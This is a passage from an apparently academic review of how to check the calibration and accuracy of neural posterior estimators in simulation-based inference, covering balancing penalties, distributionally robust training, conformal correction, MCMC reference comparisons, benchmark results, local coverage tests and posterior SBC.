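Other remedies change the training itself. *Balancing*, which Delaunoy and colleagues introduced for NRE in 2022, adds a penalty to the loss. Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors*, extended it to NPE by turning the learned posterior into a classifier,

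d(θ, x) = q(θ|x) / (q(θ|x) + p(θ)).

This is the estimated probability that θ and x came from the same simulation rather than from two separate ones. The classifier is *balanced* if its mean output over matching pairs and its mean output over mismatched pairs add up to 1. The penalty is the squared difference between this sum and 1, multiplied by a strength λ.

The exact posterior gives a balanced classifier, so with unlimited simulations the penalty does not change the optimum. Delaunoy and colleagues prove that for any balanced classifier, even an imperfect one, the ratio of the exact probability to the estimated one averages at least 1 over matching pairs. A similar result holds for mismatched pairs. A balanced classifier therefore tends to be less certain than the exact one, which pulls the posterior towards the prior. But these results concern averages, and training satisfies the balance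 condition only approximately.

With the penalty strength λ set to 100, balanced NRE was conservative on every problem tested, at every budget from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. At small budgets it gave the true parameters a lower density than ordinary NRE did, and the gap closed as the budget grew. On the particle-collision problem with 1,024 simulations, the posterior became conservative at λ ≈ 25 and collapsed to the prior, which is perfectly balanced, at λ ≈ 1,000 and above.

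The results for NPE were less uniform. Balanced NPE was conservative on most problems but not on Two Moons, an artificial problem whose posterior is two crescents. With few simulations, it was also hard to train flows to meet the balance condition on two problems. Delaunoy and colleagues suspect this is because a flow has to learn the shape of the prior, which NRE receives as a known factor. Starting the flow close to the prior reduced the difficulty.

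A more direct approach is to penalise wrong coverage itself. Whether a region contains the true parameter is a yes-or-no outcome, so gradient descent cannot optimise it directly. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues, 2023) replaces this outcome with a smooth approximation. On six problems, the method matched or beat earlier ones on both coverage and the density at the true parameters. The drawback is that training must estimate coverage for each batch of simulations.

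When very few simulations are available, Delaunoy uses Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. The posterior is an average over 100 networks drawn from this distribution. Before training, Delaunoy tunes the distribution so that this average is already close to calibrated. With as few as about ten simulations, the trained posteriors were conservative or only slightly overconfident on average across credibility levels. But the method could need orders of magnitude more simulations than ordinary NPE to produce equally informative posteriors.

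Reducing the influence of the initial distribution eased this problem. In a cosmology test with 1,800 training and 200 test simulations, a Bayesian network with this adjustment was conservative and gave the true parameters a higher density than a single ordinary network did. Each simulation had taken roughly 800 processor hours, so the extra computing time for running many networks hardly mattered.

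### Distributionally robust training

Laplante and colleagues criticise the earlier penalties as heuristics that can make posteriors too wide and give no guarantee about coverage. They attribute overconfidence to overfitting to a finite set of simulations. Their method, DRO-NPE, minimises the worst loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ε of the training set. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

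Because this worst case is hard to compute, they minimise an approximate upper bound:

L + ε √( (1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ log q(θᵢ|xᵢ)‖² ).

The gradient is taken with respect to both the parameters and the data. It is large where the learned density changes steeply around a training pair, so the added term discourages narrow peaks there.

In the Gaussian example with unlimited simulations, if we hold the centre at x/2, the minimum is at a variance of 0.5 + 1.58ε. With ε = 0.1, the 90% intervals would contain the true parameter 94% of the time. The method widens the posterior even when there is no overfitting to correct, so ε should shrink as the number of simulations grows.

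Laplante and colleagues prove that if ε is large enough, the worst-case loss is, with high probability, at least as large as the loss on unlimited data. This bound limits the error in coverage. But the values of ε they can calculate from theory are far too conservative to use, so they instead choose ε on held-out simulations, using a measure that penalises both overconfidence and excess width. The guarantee therefore does not strictly cover the networks they train.

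They compared four training methods on four problems, with budgets of up to 16,384 simulations and five random seeds.

| Problem | Standard NPE | Balanced NPE | NPE with coverage penalty | DRO-NPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLCP | Overconfident | Conservative | Not reliably conservative | Conservative |
| Predators and prey | Overconfident | Overconfident at low budgets | Conservative | Slightly overconfident with 1,024 simulations |
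| Two Moons | Near calibrated on average | Conservative, too wide at large budgets | Conservative | Near calibrated |
| Robot arm (inverse kinematics) | Near calibrated on average | Overconfident at low budgets, too wide at large ones | Conservative, but some runs failed | Near calibrated |

DRO-NPE also gave the true parameters the highest density overall. But none of the networks in this comparison used early stopping, a standard way to limit overfitting, so its advantage over carefully trained NPE may be smaller. The balanced flows were conservative on Two Moons, where Delaunoy and colleagues' balanced flows had been overconfident. A method's results evidently depend on the network and its training as well as on the penalty.

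In a cosmology test with 900 training simulations, standard NPE was severely overconfident, the two earlier penalties reduced the overconfidence, and DRO-NPE came closest to calibration. Only 100 simulations remained for testing, which is enough to detect severe overconfidence but not to distinguish methods with similar coverage. Training took about 1.25 times as long as standard NPE on a GPU. Choosing ε added much more time, in one case raising it from 93 seconds to 1,521.

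### Adjusting the regions after training

If only the credible regions matter, an analyst can correct them without retraining. Hermans and colleagues suggest measuring coverage at many levels and using the level that has the desired coverage. For the narrow flow with 0.8 times the true standard deviation, the 96% intervals have 90% coverage, so the analyst would report them as 90% intervals.

*Conformal prediction* makes such a correction exact for a finite number of held-out simulations. Delaunoy describes a version by Patel and colleagues, which gives each held-out pair the score 1/q(θ|x). With 99 pairs and a target of 90%, the analyst sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. The region for a new dataset contains every parameter value whose score is at or below the threshold. As with SBC ranks, the score of a new pair is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions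 when ranked among the other 99, so it falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time. This is true however bad the network is, provided the new pair comes from the same prior and simulator. The guarantee averages over possible sets of held-out pairs. With one particular set of 99, the actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 by about 1.

Achieving this average guarantee can make individual regions worse. Suppose a flow has learned every posterior exactly, and half of the datasets have Gaussian posteriors ten times as wide as the other half. Its ordinary 90% regions contain 90% of the posterior probability for every dataset. The conformal method applies one density threshold to all datasets, so its regions would contain about 99% of the probability for each narrow posterior and about 81% for each wide one.

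Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *CP4SBI*, address this weakness with corrections that vary with the data. One variant calibrates locally with regression trees, and the other uses the cumulative distribution function of the score. They prove local coverage guarantees for finite samples and report better uncertainty estimates for both flows and diffusion models. However, Delaunoy cites a theorem by Vovk that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee useful coverage separately for every possible value of continuous data. Adjusting the regions also leaves the approximate posterior unchanged, so its draws remain as inaccurate as before.

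### Objections to the conservative view

Credible regions that are too wide waste information that may have been expensive to collect. When a posterior's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements, making it 25% too wide is equivalent to discarding 36% of them. In the extreme case, an approximation that always returns the prior passes the coverage test without using any data.

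Hermans and colleagues accept this and recommend also reporting the *expected information gain*, the average of log q(θ|x) − log p(θ) over simulated pairs. In the Gaussian example it is 0.347 for the exact posterior, 0.303 for one that is 25% too wide, and 0 for the prior. Together, the two measures distinguish a slightly cautious posterior from a useless one. How much information is worth giving up for safety depends on how the posterior will be used. The case for caution is strongest when a scientist wants to exclude parameter values, and weaker when the posterior feeds into a decision, because exaggerated uncertainty can then lead to needless precautions.

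Delaunoy's more technical objection is that HPD regions depend on how one writes the parameter. For a standard Gaussian θ, the 95% HPD interval runs from about −1.95 to 1.95. For exp(θ), it runs from 0.03 to 5.23, whereas transforming the original endpoints would give 0.14 and 7.02. The exact posterior is calibrated in any form, but an approximation can be conservative in one and overconfident in another. For example, stretching the centre of a too-wide posterior lowers the density there, which can exclude the centre from the region even though the true parameter usually lies near it. Delaunoy suggests choosing a form in which experts would regard a flat distribution as uncertain, or using regions that do not depend on the form.

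The most serious objection is that good average coverage does not guarantee good coverage for the dataset a scientist has observed. If a network's 90% regions hold 80% of the true posterior for half of all datasets and 100% for the other half, its average coverage is exactly 90%. Hermans and colleagues concede the point and refer to separate tests of local coverage. Failing a test of average coverage is still informative, since a network that is overconfident on average must be overconfident on some datasets.

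Delaunoy would prefer a guarantee for the particular observation but doubts that one is attainable, because most methods that aim for it train another network, which has its own errors. In the thesis, Delaunoy instead proposes that scientists change their practice. They would treat a model that fails an approximate test as improbable rather than refuted, and would reconsider it if they later found fault with the approximation.

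## The view that a learned posterior should be compared with an MCMC reference

Expected coverage is an average over datasets, but a scientist usually has one dataset and wants the learned posterior q(θ|x) to match the true posterior p(θ|x) for that dataset. The most direct check is to draw samples from both and compare them. Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference*, call a measured distance between the two posteriors the "gold standard". Measuring it requires the true posterior or a good substitute, usually long MCMC runs.

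In the Gaussian example, an approximation that always returns the prior passes calibration tests, but a single comparison at x = 3 would show that it is wrong. The prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the exact posterior at x = 3 has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.71.

Lueckmann and colleagues also examined two measures that need no reference and take less computation. One is the learned density at the true parameters, which is informative only when averaged over many datasets. With ten datasets, a common number in earlier papers, its correlation with a direct comparison to the reference was only 0.3 on the Two Moons problem. The other is the distance between the observed data and new data simulated from the learned posterior. A posterior that has collapsed onto one good parameter value can do very well on this measure.

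### Running a comparison

A comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose the test datasets. Datasets simulated from the prior are representative, and the analyst can add others of special interest. Wieland and colleagues used both prior draws and hand-picked parameter values that represent plausible epidemics.
2. For each dataset, run several long chains from different starting points and discard the early part of each.
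3. Check that the chains have converged and contain enough information.
4. Draw a similar number of samples from the flow and compare the two sets, first one parameter at a time and then jointly.
5. Compare two independent reference runs in the same way, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

For the third step, Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set explicit standards in *posteriordb*, a database of Bayesian models with reference draws. They accept MCMC output as a reference only if it has at least 10,000 draws per parameter and the correlation between successive draws is below 0.05 in absolute value. They also require an R̂ below 1.01 for every parameter. R̂ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and it is close to 1 when the chains agree. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the gradient-based form of MCMC that Stan uses, must also produce no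 divergent transitions, which are numerical failures in parts of the posterior that curve sharply. Chains that pass these checks can still be wrong. Magnusson and colleagues consider MCMC a last resort, after exact formulas and independent sampling.

Sometimes a reference can be obtained only by rewriting the model. In the eight schools model, a standard hierarchical example, the usual parameters have a funnel-shaped posterior that HMC explores badly, so the database takes its reference from an equivalent version of the model that is easier to sample.

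The simplest comparisons in the fourth step are the difference in means, in units of the reference standard deviation, and the ratio of standard deviations. With 10,000 independent draws, the reference mean has a standard error of 0.01 standard deviations, and the reference standard deviation is accurate to about 0.7%. The narrow flow, at 0.8 times the true width, would be detectable from a single dataset, whereas a rank test needs hundreds. Quantiles matter because they set the ends of credible intervals. The narrow flow's 5% quantile is too high by 0.33 standard deviations, while the standard error of the reference quantile is only 0.02.

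None of these comparisons checks the joint shape, so they can miss the same errors that separate rank tests miss. Correlations, scatter plots, or a single distance between the two joint distributions can reveal those errors.

### Three distances

The *classifier two-sample test* (C2ST) pools equal numbers of draws from the two posteriors, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and reports the classifier's accuracy on held-out draws. Lueckmann and colleagues used a small neural network and five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the draws serves once as the test set. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an accuracy of 1 means the classifier separates the two sets of draws completely.

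The best possible accuracy has a simple meaning. Suppose a classifier attributes every θ in a region A to the reference and every other θ to the learned posterior. Half of the draws come from each distribution, so its accuracy is

½ p(A) + ½ (1 − q(A)) = ½ + ½ (p(A) − q(A)).

The best classifier makes p(A) − q(A) as large as possible by including every θ at which p is greater than q. The largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any region is their *total variation distance*, TV(p, q) = ½ ∫ |p(θ|x) − q(θ|x)| dθ. Therefore

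best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(p, q).

If the best possible C2ST accuracy is 0.55, the total variation distance between the learned and true posteriors is 0.10, so a 90% credible region of the learned posterior holds at least 80% of the true posterior's probability. At an accuracy of 0.70, the region is guaranteed to hold only 50%.

A C2ST score near 0.5 can mean either that the learned posterior is good or that the classifier is poor. C2ST also gives little weight to rare regions. If a flow misses a separate peak with 2% of the probability and is otherwise right, even the best possible classifier scores only 0.51. Scores are hard to compare between problems because small errors in each parameter add up. For the narrow flow, the best possible score is 0.55 with one parameter and 0.69 with ten independent parameters that each have the same error. Once the distributions barely overlap, the score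 stays near 1 however far apart they are. The test needs draws from the true posterior, although *L-C2ST* (2023) introduces a variant that does not.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares average similarities. A kernel k(a, b), usually exp(−‖a − b‖²/2ℓ²), gives two parameter values a similarity near 1 if they are much closer than the length scale ℓ, and near 0 if they are much farther apart. If θ and θ′ are independent draws from the reference, and φ and φ′ from the learned posterior, then

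MMD² = E[k(θ, θ′)] + E[k(φ, φ′)] − 2 E[k(θ, φ)].

With this kernel, MMD² is zero only when the distributions agree, but a poor choice of ℓ can hide large errors. A common rule sets ℓ to the median distance between draws. On Two Moons, whose posterior is two separate crescents, Lueckmann and colleagues found that this rule gave ℓ = 1.78, although the typical distance within one crescent is only 0.09. MMD² was then 0.0073 for rejection sampling and 0.0077 for a neural method, which suggests that rejection sampling was slightly better. But a classifier could tell the rejection samples from the reference with 79% accuracy and was at chance for the neural method. With ℓ set to 0.09, MMD² agreed with the classifier, at 0.0074 for rejection sampling and 0.0004 for the neural method.

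The *1-Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For one parameter, the analyst can estimate it by sorting two equally large sets of draws and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank. The result is easy to interpret because it is in the parameter's units. With several parameters, the one with the largest numerical range can dominate the distance, so the analyst has to choose a sensible scale. Even two finite sets of draws from the same distribution have a positive distance, which is why the comparison between reference runs is important.

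The table compares three wrong posteriors for the Gaussian example. The MMD length scale is 0.67, the median distance between draws from the exact posterior.

| Learned posterior | Best C2ST accuracy | MMD² | 1-Wasserstein distance | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.8 times the true one | 0.554 | 0.0091 | 0.113 | 81% |
| Standard deviation 1.2 times the true one | 0.544 | 0.0068 | 0.113 | 95% |
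| Right width, centre off by 0.113 | 0.532 | 0.0049 | 0.113 | 90% |

The Wasserstein distance is the same for all three, despite their different coverage. The other two distances do not show the direction of the error either. The objection of Hermans and colleagues therefore applies to all three distances, and an analyst still needs the means and standard deviations.

Distances can also differ in which errors they detect. *Diffusion posterior sampling for simulation-based inference in tall data settings* (2024) applied C2ST, MMD and a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages over one-dimensional projections to the same benchmark problems. On one problem with a multimodal posterior, MMD was low for every method, even though C2ST was 0.7 or more and the Wasserstein distance also revealed errors. On another, MMD showed errors accumulating as the number of observations grew, but the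 Wasserstein distance was uninformative.

### The 2021 benchmark

Early papers on neural simulation-based inference used different test problems and measures, so their results were hard to compare. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore assembled ten problems for which they could compute the likelihood and obtain reference posteriors. Eight were purely statistical, and the other two were an epidemic model and a predator–prey model. For each problem, they simulated ten datasets and produced 10,000 reference draws per dataset. They then ran eight methods with budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 simulations.

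Most of the references did not come from plain MCMC. Three Gaussian problems had exact formulas, and Two Moons had its own sampler. On SLCP and the two applied models, the team used a longer procedure because standard MCMC methods struggled with posteriors that have several modes. They first obtained 10,000 preliminary draws and trained a flow on them. They then proposed parameters from a mixture of 90% flow and 10% prior, and accepted each proposal with probability

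p(x|θ) p(θ) / (M g(θ)),

where g is the density of the mixture and M is a constant large enough to keep this ratio at or below 1. The acceptance step uses the true likelihood, so errors in the flow affect the speed of the procedure but not the distribution of the accepted draws, provided M is large enough. The team raised M until at least 100,000 proposals in a row required no further increase. When they ran the whole procedure twice, C2ST could not distinguish the two sets of draws.

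Comparison with these references showed that no method solved SLCP or the predator–prey model within the budget, and that no method was best on every problem. Some neural methods learn the likelihood and then sample the posterior with MCMC, and the comparison also showed that their single chains often got stuck in one mode. Running 100 chains in parallel, with better starting points, made the results substantially more accurate.

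The benchmark is still widely used. *Pawsterior* (2026) describes reporting C2ST on it as standard practice, and *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses the same test. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) also reports coverage. The coverage of its posterior was close to the stated level on eight of the ten problems, but the posterior was clearly overconfident on a version of SLCP that adds 92 uninformative measurements to the data.

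*Two-Phase Rapid Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) extended the benchmark by changing the priors of several problems, which required new references. To check the SLCP procedure, it recreated one of the original references and obtained a C2ST accuracy of 0.50 against the stored draws.

*Conditional diffusions for amortized neural posterior estimation* (Chen, Bansal and Scott, 2025) added problems whose likelihood is known but whose posterior is hard to sample. In one, the data are a sum of three cosines of two parameters plus noise, and the posterior has many ridges and peaks. A flow with 32 layers missed several clear peaks. A diffusion model with four layers and about the same number of weights reproduced the shape much better, though not perfectly. In another problem, the "witch's hat", the posterior has a narrow peak on a broad, flat base. The time one common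 MCMC method needs to explore this posterior grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Magnusson and colleagues' database contains 147 posteriors from a wider range of statistical models. Only 46 have reference draws, partly because current MCMC methods cannot handle some of the most difficult posteriors.

### Two recent comparisons with flows

In *From Mice to Trains*, Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues (2026) trained flows to infer the parameters of random graphs. In the version they compared with MCMC, each node has type A or B, and the three unknown parameters are the probabilities of an edge between two A nodes, two B nodes and a mixed pair. They used the BayesFlow package to train a summary network and a coupling flow on 480,000 simulated graphs, then tested them on 500 new ones. They also ran four MCMC chains in Stan for each test graph.

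Both methods were well calibrated for all three probabilities. The flow's posterior medians closely matched Stan's, and the 95% intervals had similar widths. Training took 39 minutes, after which the flow took less than a second in total to produce 500 draws for every test graph. Stan took 33 minutes for the 500 graphs.

The two methods differed on a fourth test quantity, the log-likelihood, for which only MCMC was well calibrated. Jedhoff and colleagues find this unsurprising because the flow learned from simulations and not from the likelihood. But the exact posterior minimizes the NPE loss, and the log-likelihood would be calibrated under it, so the result shows an error in the flow. The error may be small, since the medians and intervals agreed so well, or it may lie in the joint shape of the posterior.

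This was also an easy case. The edges are independent and the prior is uniform between 0.1 and 0.9, so the exact posterior is a product of three beta distributions restricted to that range. The posterior depends only on the numbers of edges and possible edges of each type.

Wieland and colleagues faced a harder problem, because their epidemic models contain unobserved random infections. They compared flows with particle MCMC, which estimates the likelihood at each step by simulating many possible epidemics and weighting them by how well they match the data. For two smaller models, SIS and SIR, they also computed a reference by running HMC on a version of the model that divides time into small steps. People who recover can catch the disease again in the SIS model, but become immune in the SIR model.

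They measured 1-Wasserstein distances between the logarithms of the parameters, so a distance of 0.1 corresponds to an average change of about 10% in the parameter values. The ranges below come from repeated subsamples of 1,000 draws.

| Comparison | SIS model, 8 datasets | SIR model, 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| HMC with a second HMC run | 0.056–0.119 | 0.034–0.096 |
| Particle MCMC with HMC | 0.058–0.124 | 0.048–0.125 |
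| Flow with HMC | 0.065–0.176 | 0.076–0.183 |

The flow was somewhat farther from the reference than particle MCMC was, but much of the flow's distance could be sampling noise. The SIS results leave out two of the ten original datasets. For one, even two HMC runs were unusually far apart. For the other, the flow and particle MCMC agreed with each other but not with HMC, which raises doubts about the reference.

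For the SIR model, SBC gave independent evidence of an error in the flow. The rank histograms for the infection rate mostly sloped upwards, which indicates that the flow's posterior was shifted downwards, and the comparison with HMC showed a small shift in the same direction. Coverage on the 12 datasets was much less informative. The flow's 95% intervals contained 20 of the 24 true values (83.3%), and the HMC intervals contained 21 (87.5%).

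### Where a comparison is not possible

The simulators for which NPE is most useful often have no usable likelihood, and therefore no MCMC reference. Deistler and colleagues point out that many contain thousands of unobserved random variables. *GenSBI* includes applications to gravitational waves and gravitational lensing that have no reference posterior. Wieland and colleagues could not compute an HMC reference for their largest epidemic model, which follows two variants of a virus. The particle MCMC posteriors for that model were mostly narrower than the flow's and lay inside them, but without a reference they could not tell which were right.

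Analysts can instead test a simpler version of the problem, but the simplification may remove the part that is difficult for the network. Jedhoff and colleagues obtained a usable likelihood by removing their graph model's fourth parameter, which controls how often nodes with a common neighbour become connected. In the original model, the same kind of summary network and flow was well calibrated for the three edge probabilities but not for the fourth parameter.

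The reference method can also affect which datasets enter the comparison. Wieland and colleagues discarded simulated epidemics with almost no variation because these made the particle filter unstable. The comparison would therefore not show a flow's errors on such data.

Computation limits how many datasets can be checked against an MCMC reference. Stan took about four seconds per graph, so Jedhoff and colleagues could test 500 graphs. Wieland and colleagues ran four chains of 50,000 steps and simulated 200 trajectories at each step. That is 40 million trajectories for one dataset, compared with the 100,000 used to train each flow.

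Comparisons on a small number of datasets can easily miss rare failures. If a flow is badly wrong on 5% of datasets, ten random datasets will include none of them 60% of the time. Even if all ten comparisons are perfect, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 26%. After 500 perfect comparisons, it would be 0.6%. For several of the harder problems in the 2021 benchmark, including SLCP and the predator–prey model, the package still has reference draws for only ten datasets, as Cabezas and colleagues note. An analyst can look for failures by choosing unusual datasets, but the failure rate on those datasets doesn't estimate the rate on typical data.

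## The view that the check should concern the observed dataset

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two groups who need calibration tests. Developers of software and models want methods that work on a wide range of data, so ordinary SBC, which the paper calls *prior SBC*, suits them. Analysts who have already collected their data want to know whether the posterior is right for that dataset, so they have little use for a failure rate over all possible datasets.

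A flow can have good average coverage and still fail at the observed dataset, especially when similar datasets are rare under the prior. It can also fail on average only because of datasets that look nothing like the observed one. Analysts often choose broad priors to express how little they know, and such priors can produce many unrealistic datasets. Dax and colleagues add that a failed average test gives little information about which datasets caused the failure.

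With a reference posterior, the analyst can easily measure coverage at one dataset by computing the share of reference draws that fall inside the learned credible region. Cabezas and colleagues did this with 1,000 draws per dataset, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point at the 90% level. Without a reference, the analyst can estimate coverage from similar simulated datasets or run a form of SBC that keeps the observed data fixed.

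### Estimating coverage from similar datasets

For each simulated pair of parameters and data, the learned 90% region either contains the true parameter or does not. The coverage at a dataset x is the probability, given x, that it does. A regression of the binary outcome (contained or not) on the simulated data can estimate this probability.

In the Gaussian example, such a regression would show that the network that always returns the prior has 98% coverage near x = 0 and 58% near x = 3, although its average coverage is 90%.

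In *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (2018), Lee, Nicholls and Ryder estimated coverage at the observed data in this way, using logistic regression on summary statistics. They attribute a cruder form of localisation to *Diagnostic tools of approximate Bayesian computation using the coverage property* (2013), which kept only simulated datasets in a region around the observed one.

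Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, extended the regression to all levels at once and turned it into a formal test. For a single parameter, let u be the share of the learned posterior that lies below the true value, and let

r_α(x) = P(u < α | x).

They prove that the learned posterior at x equals the true one if and only if r_α(x) = α for every α between 0 and 1. Their *local coverage test* estimates these probabilities and measures how far they are from α:

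1. Simulate new pairs of parameters and data, and compute u for each.
2. For each α on a grid, record whether u < α, and fit a regression of this outcome on the data.
3. At the observed dataset, average the squared differences between the estimated r_α and α over the grid.
4. Replace every u with a uniform random number, refit the regressions and recompute the average. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that give a larger average than the real one.

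A plot of r_α from the fitted regressions against α also shows whether the approximate posterior at that dataset is shifted, too narrow or too wide. The estimated coverage of its central 90% interval is r₀.₉₅ − r₀.₀₅.

Zhao and colleagues tried the test on a network that infers a galaxy's rotation angle from a simulated image of 20 × 20 pixels. In the simulations, 90% of the galaxies were nearly round and 10% were elongated. They chose the network with the lowest loss on held-out data. In the local tests, its posteriors were generally good for the round galaxies but severely biased for the elongated ones. An astronomer could therefore reasonably use this network on an image of a round galaxy but not on an image of an elongated one.

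If there are several parameters, the analyst can test each one separately or replace u with the density-based share used to check HPD regions. The exact posterior passes the density-based test at every dataset, but some wrong posteriors can too.

### The cost and the choice of regressor

A grid of 20 levels with 200 repetitions needs 4,020 regressions. They are usually quick to fit, and the same fits work for any observed dataset. Getting enough simulations near the observed data is harder. In the Gaussian example, only about 150 of 10,000 simulated measurements fall within 0.25 of x = 3. A coverage estimate from these alone would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for average coverage from all 10,000. A regression can also use more distant datasets, but only if coverage changes smoothly with the data.

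When the data have many dimensions, there may be no simulations similar to the real dataset. Lee and colleagues found that their regression gave no sensible estimates on a large problem, because the simulated datasets did not surround the real one and the regression had to extrapolate. They also tried drawing parameters from the approximate posterior, keeping the simulated datasets close to the real one, and reweighting them to correct for the change of distribution. This worked on some harder problems, but the weights were too unstable on the largest problem.

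The test's sensitivity depends on the regressor. One that smooths too heavily returns the average coverage everywhere and hides a local failure. Because step 4 refits the same regressor on random numbers, a poor choice does not cause extra false alarms when the learned posterior is right everywhere. But if the posterior is wrong at neighbouring datasets, those errors can affect the estimate at the observed one. Zhao and colleagues recommend the regressor with the smallest squared error on held-out data.

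The regressor's inputs also determine which errors the check can detect. The flow that received only the first of ten measurements gives the exact posterior for that measurement, so a regression on the first measurement alone would show 90% coverage everywhere. But if the first measurement is 2 and the exact posterior given all ten has mean 0, the flow's 90% interval contains only 71% of the true posterior. The regression can detect this error only if it also receives the other measurements. Using the output of the flow's own summary network as the input is convenient, but the test then cannot detect whether that network lost information.

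An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows the same effect. They used a model with only one of two correlated variables to predict an outcome that depended on both. The model passed the usual uniformity test on 200 points. A global version of their test, which used both variables and averaged the local statistic over the test points, rejected the model (p = 0.004).

Deistler and colleagues warn that a diagnostic relying on a second trained network can itself be wrong. The warning also applies to the local classifier test L-C2ST. It matters even more when analysts use a diagnostic's estimate to correct their results. For example, *Calibrating approximate Bayesian credible intervals of gravitational-wave parameters* (2023) estimates coverage at one observed signal and then picks the nominal level whose estimated coverage matches the desired level.

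### Why prior SBC cannot simply start from the posterior

*Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) shows that SBC fails, even when inference is exact, if an analyst draws the true parameters from the posterior instead of the prior and changes nothing else. The aim of this change is to concentrate the simulations near the observed data. The paper demonstrates the failure with the same Gaussian model as the running example.

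If the observed measurement is 3, the true parameters come from N(1.5, 1/2). Each fit to a new measurement still uses the original prior, which pulls the estimate halfway back to zero, so the posterior means average 0.75. The true parameter lies above the posterior median 89% of the time, and the exact 90% intervals contain it only 75% of the time. An analyst who adjusted the exact posterior to remove this apparent error would move its mean from 1.5 to 2.25 and shrink its standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61.

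The error arises because the parameters come from one distribution while the fits use another as the prior. Posterior SBC removes the mismatch by fitting the observed and new data together, so that the posterior given the observed data serves as the prior both for drawing the parameters and for fitting the new data.

### How posterior SBC works

Let x₀ be the observed dataset. The test has four steps:

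1. Draw a parameter θ′ from the learned posterior given x₀.
2. Simulate a new dataset x′ from θ′.
3. Draw M values from the learned posterior given x₀ and x′ together, called the *augmented posterior*.
4. Find the rank of θ′ among these M values. Repeat all the steps many times and compare the ranks with a uniform distribution.

To see why the ranks are uniform when inference is exact, let θ″ be one draw from the augmented posterior. With x₀ fixed, the joint density of θ′, x′ and θ″ is

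p(θ′|x₀) p(x′|θ′) p(θ″|x₀, x′).

If the two datasets are independent given the parameter, Bayes' theorem with p(θ′|x₀) as the prior turns the first two factors into p(x′|x₀) p(θ′|x₀, x′). The density is then

p(x′|x₀) p(θ′|x₀, x′) p(θ″|x₀, x′).

As in prior SBC, swapping θ′ and θ″ leaves the density unchanged, so θ′ is equally likely to take any rank.

For x₀ = 3 in the Gaussian example, θ′ comes from N(1.5, 1/2), and the augmented posterior is N((3 + x′)/3, 1/3). The difference between θ′ and the mean of the augmented posterior has mean zero and variance 1/3, as it should.

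The derivation does not require x₀ to have come from the model. Säilynoja and colleagues point out that the test therefore remains valid when the model is wrong, since it checks only whether the computation follows Bayes' theorem.

### Three case studies

Säilynoja and colleagues first studied a hierarchical model for 50 groups with five observations each. They used Stan to fit it in two mathematically equivalent forms. The *centred* form samples the group means directly, and the *non-centred* form samples each group's standardised deviation from the overall mean. Depending on the data, either form can have a funnel-shaped posterior that MCMC explores badly.

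Prior SBC showed no problem with either form in 500 rounds. Säilynoja and colleagues then ran posterior SBC on two datasets from opposite ends of the prior. When the groups differed greatly and the noise was small, the centred form was well calibrated, but the non-centred form failed for the overall mean and the spread between groups. When the groups were nearly identical and the noise was large, the centred form often overestimated the spread, and the non-centred form did much better.

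Stan's convergence diagnostics had also given warnings. In prior SBC, 12% of the centred fits had divergent transitions, so a careful analyst would not have relied on prior SBC alone. But these warnings do not show which parameters are wrong or in which direction, and a flow has no equivalent of them.

The second study, which used a predator–prey model and records of hare and lynx pelts from 1900 to 1920, had the opposite result. Prior SBC took 6.5 hours for 250 rounds and found a calibration problem in the log-likelihood, though not in the individual parameters. Many of the simulated populations were unrealistic, and some of their posteriors were very hard to sample. Posterior SBC ran 500 rounds in 2.5 hours, or 18 seconds per round instead of 94, and found no problem. An analyst of these pelt records would have wasted effort improving the sampler's performance on the unrealistic populations.

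In the third study, Säilynoja and colleagues trained a flow for each of two models that combine human decisions with recordings of brain activity. A summary network reduced each dataset to 32 numbers, and a coupling flow with six layers returned the posterior of eight parameters. The training datasets had between 50 and 150 observations. Prior SBC results were satisfactory for both flows, at the size of the real datasets and at twice that size.

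Posterior SBC on two real datasets gave a different result. For the first model, it found minor problems on one dataset and none on the other. For the second model, whose decision thresholds fall over time, calibration was extremely poor on both datasets for one parameter, the average time a person needs to encode what they see. With a flow, the test took only seconds.

This is good evidence that the second flow was unreliable on the real data, but it does not show why. The flow may be inaccurate in a part of the parameter space where the prior probability is low. The real data may also differ from anything the simulator produces, in which case the flow had to extrapolate. More training simulations would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

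### Starting from a suspect posterior

Posterior SBC draws its "true" parameters from the posterior being checked. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that these draws need not be correct, because an error in either the original or the augmented posterior should make the two inconsistent and the ranks non-uniform. They consider it very unlikely that a biased method would stay consistent when given more data.

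The Gaussian example only partly supports this reply. The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals for several learned posteriors when the observed measurement is 3, assuming that each network makes the same kind of error with two measurements as with one.

| Learned posterior | Coverage in prior SBC | True probability held at x = 3 | Coverage in posterior SBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 90% | 90% | 90% |
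| Standard deviation 0.8 times the true one | 81% | 81% | 87% |
| Always the prior | 90% | 58% | 90% |
| Exact for a prior variance of 4 instead of 1 | 93% | 79% | 90% |

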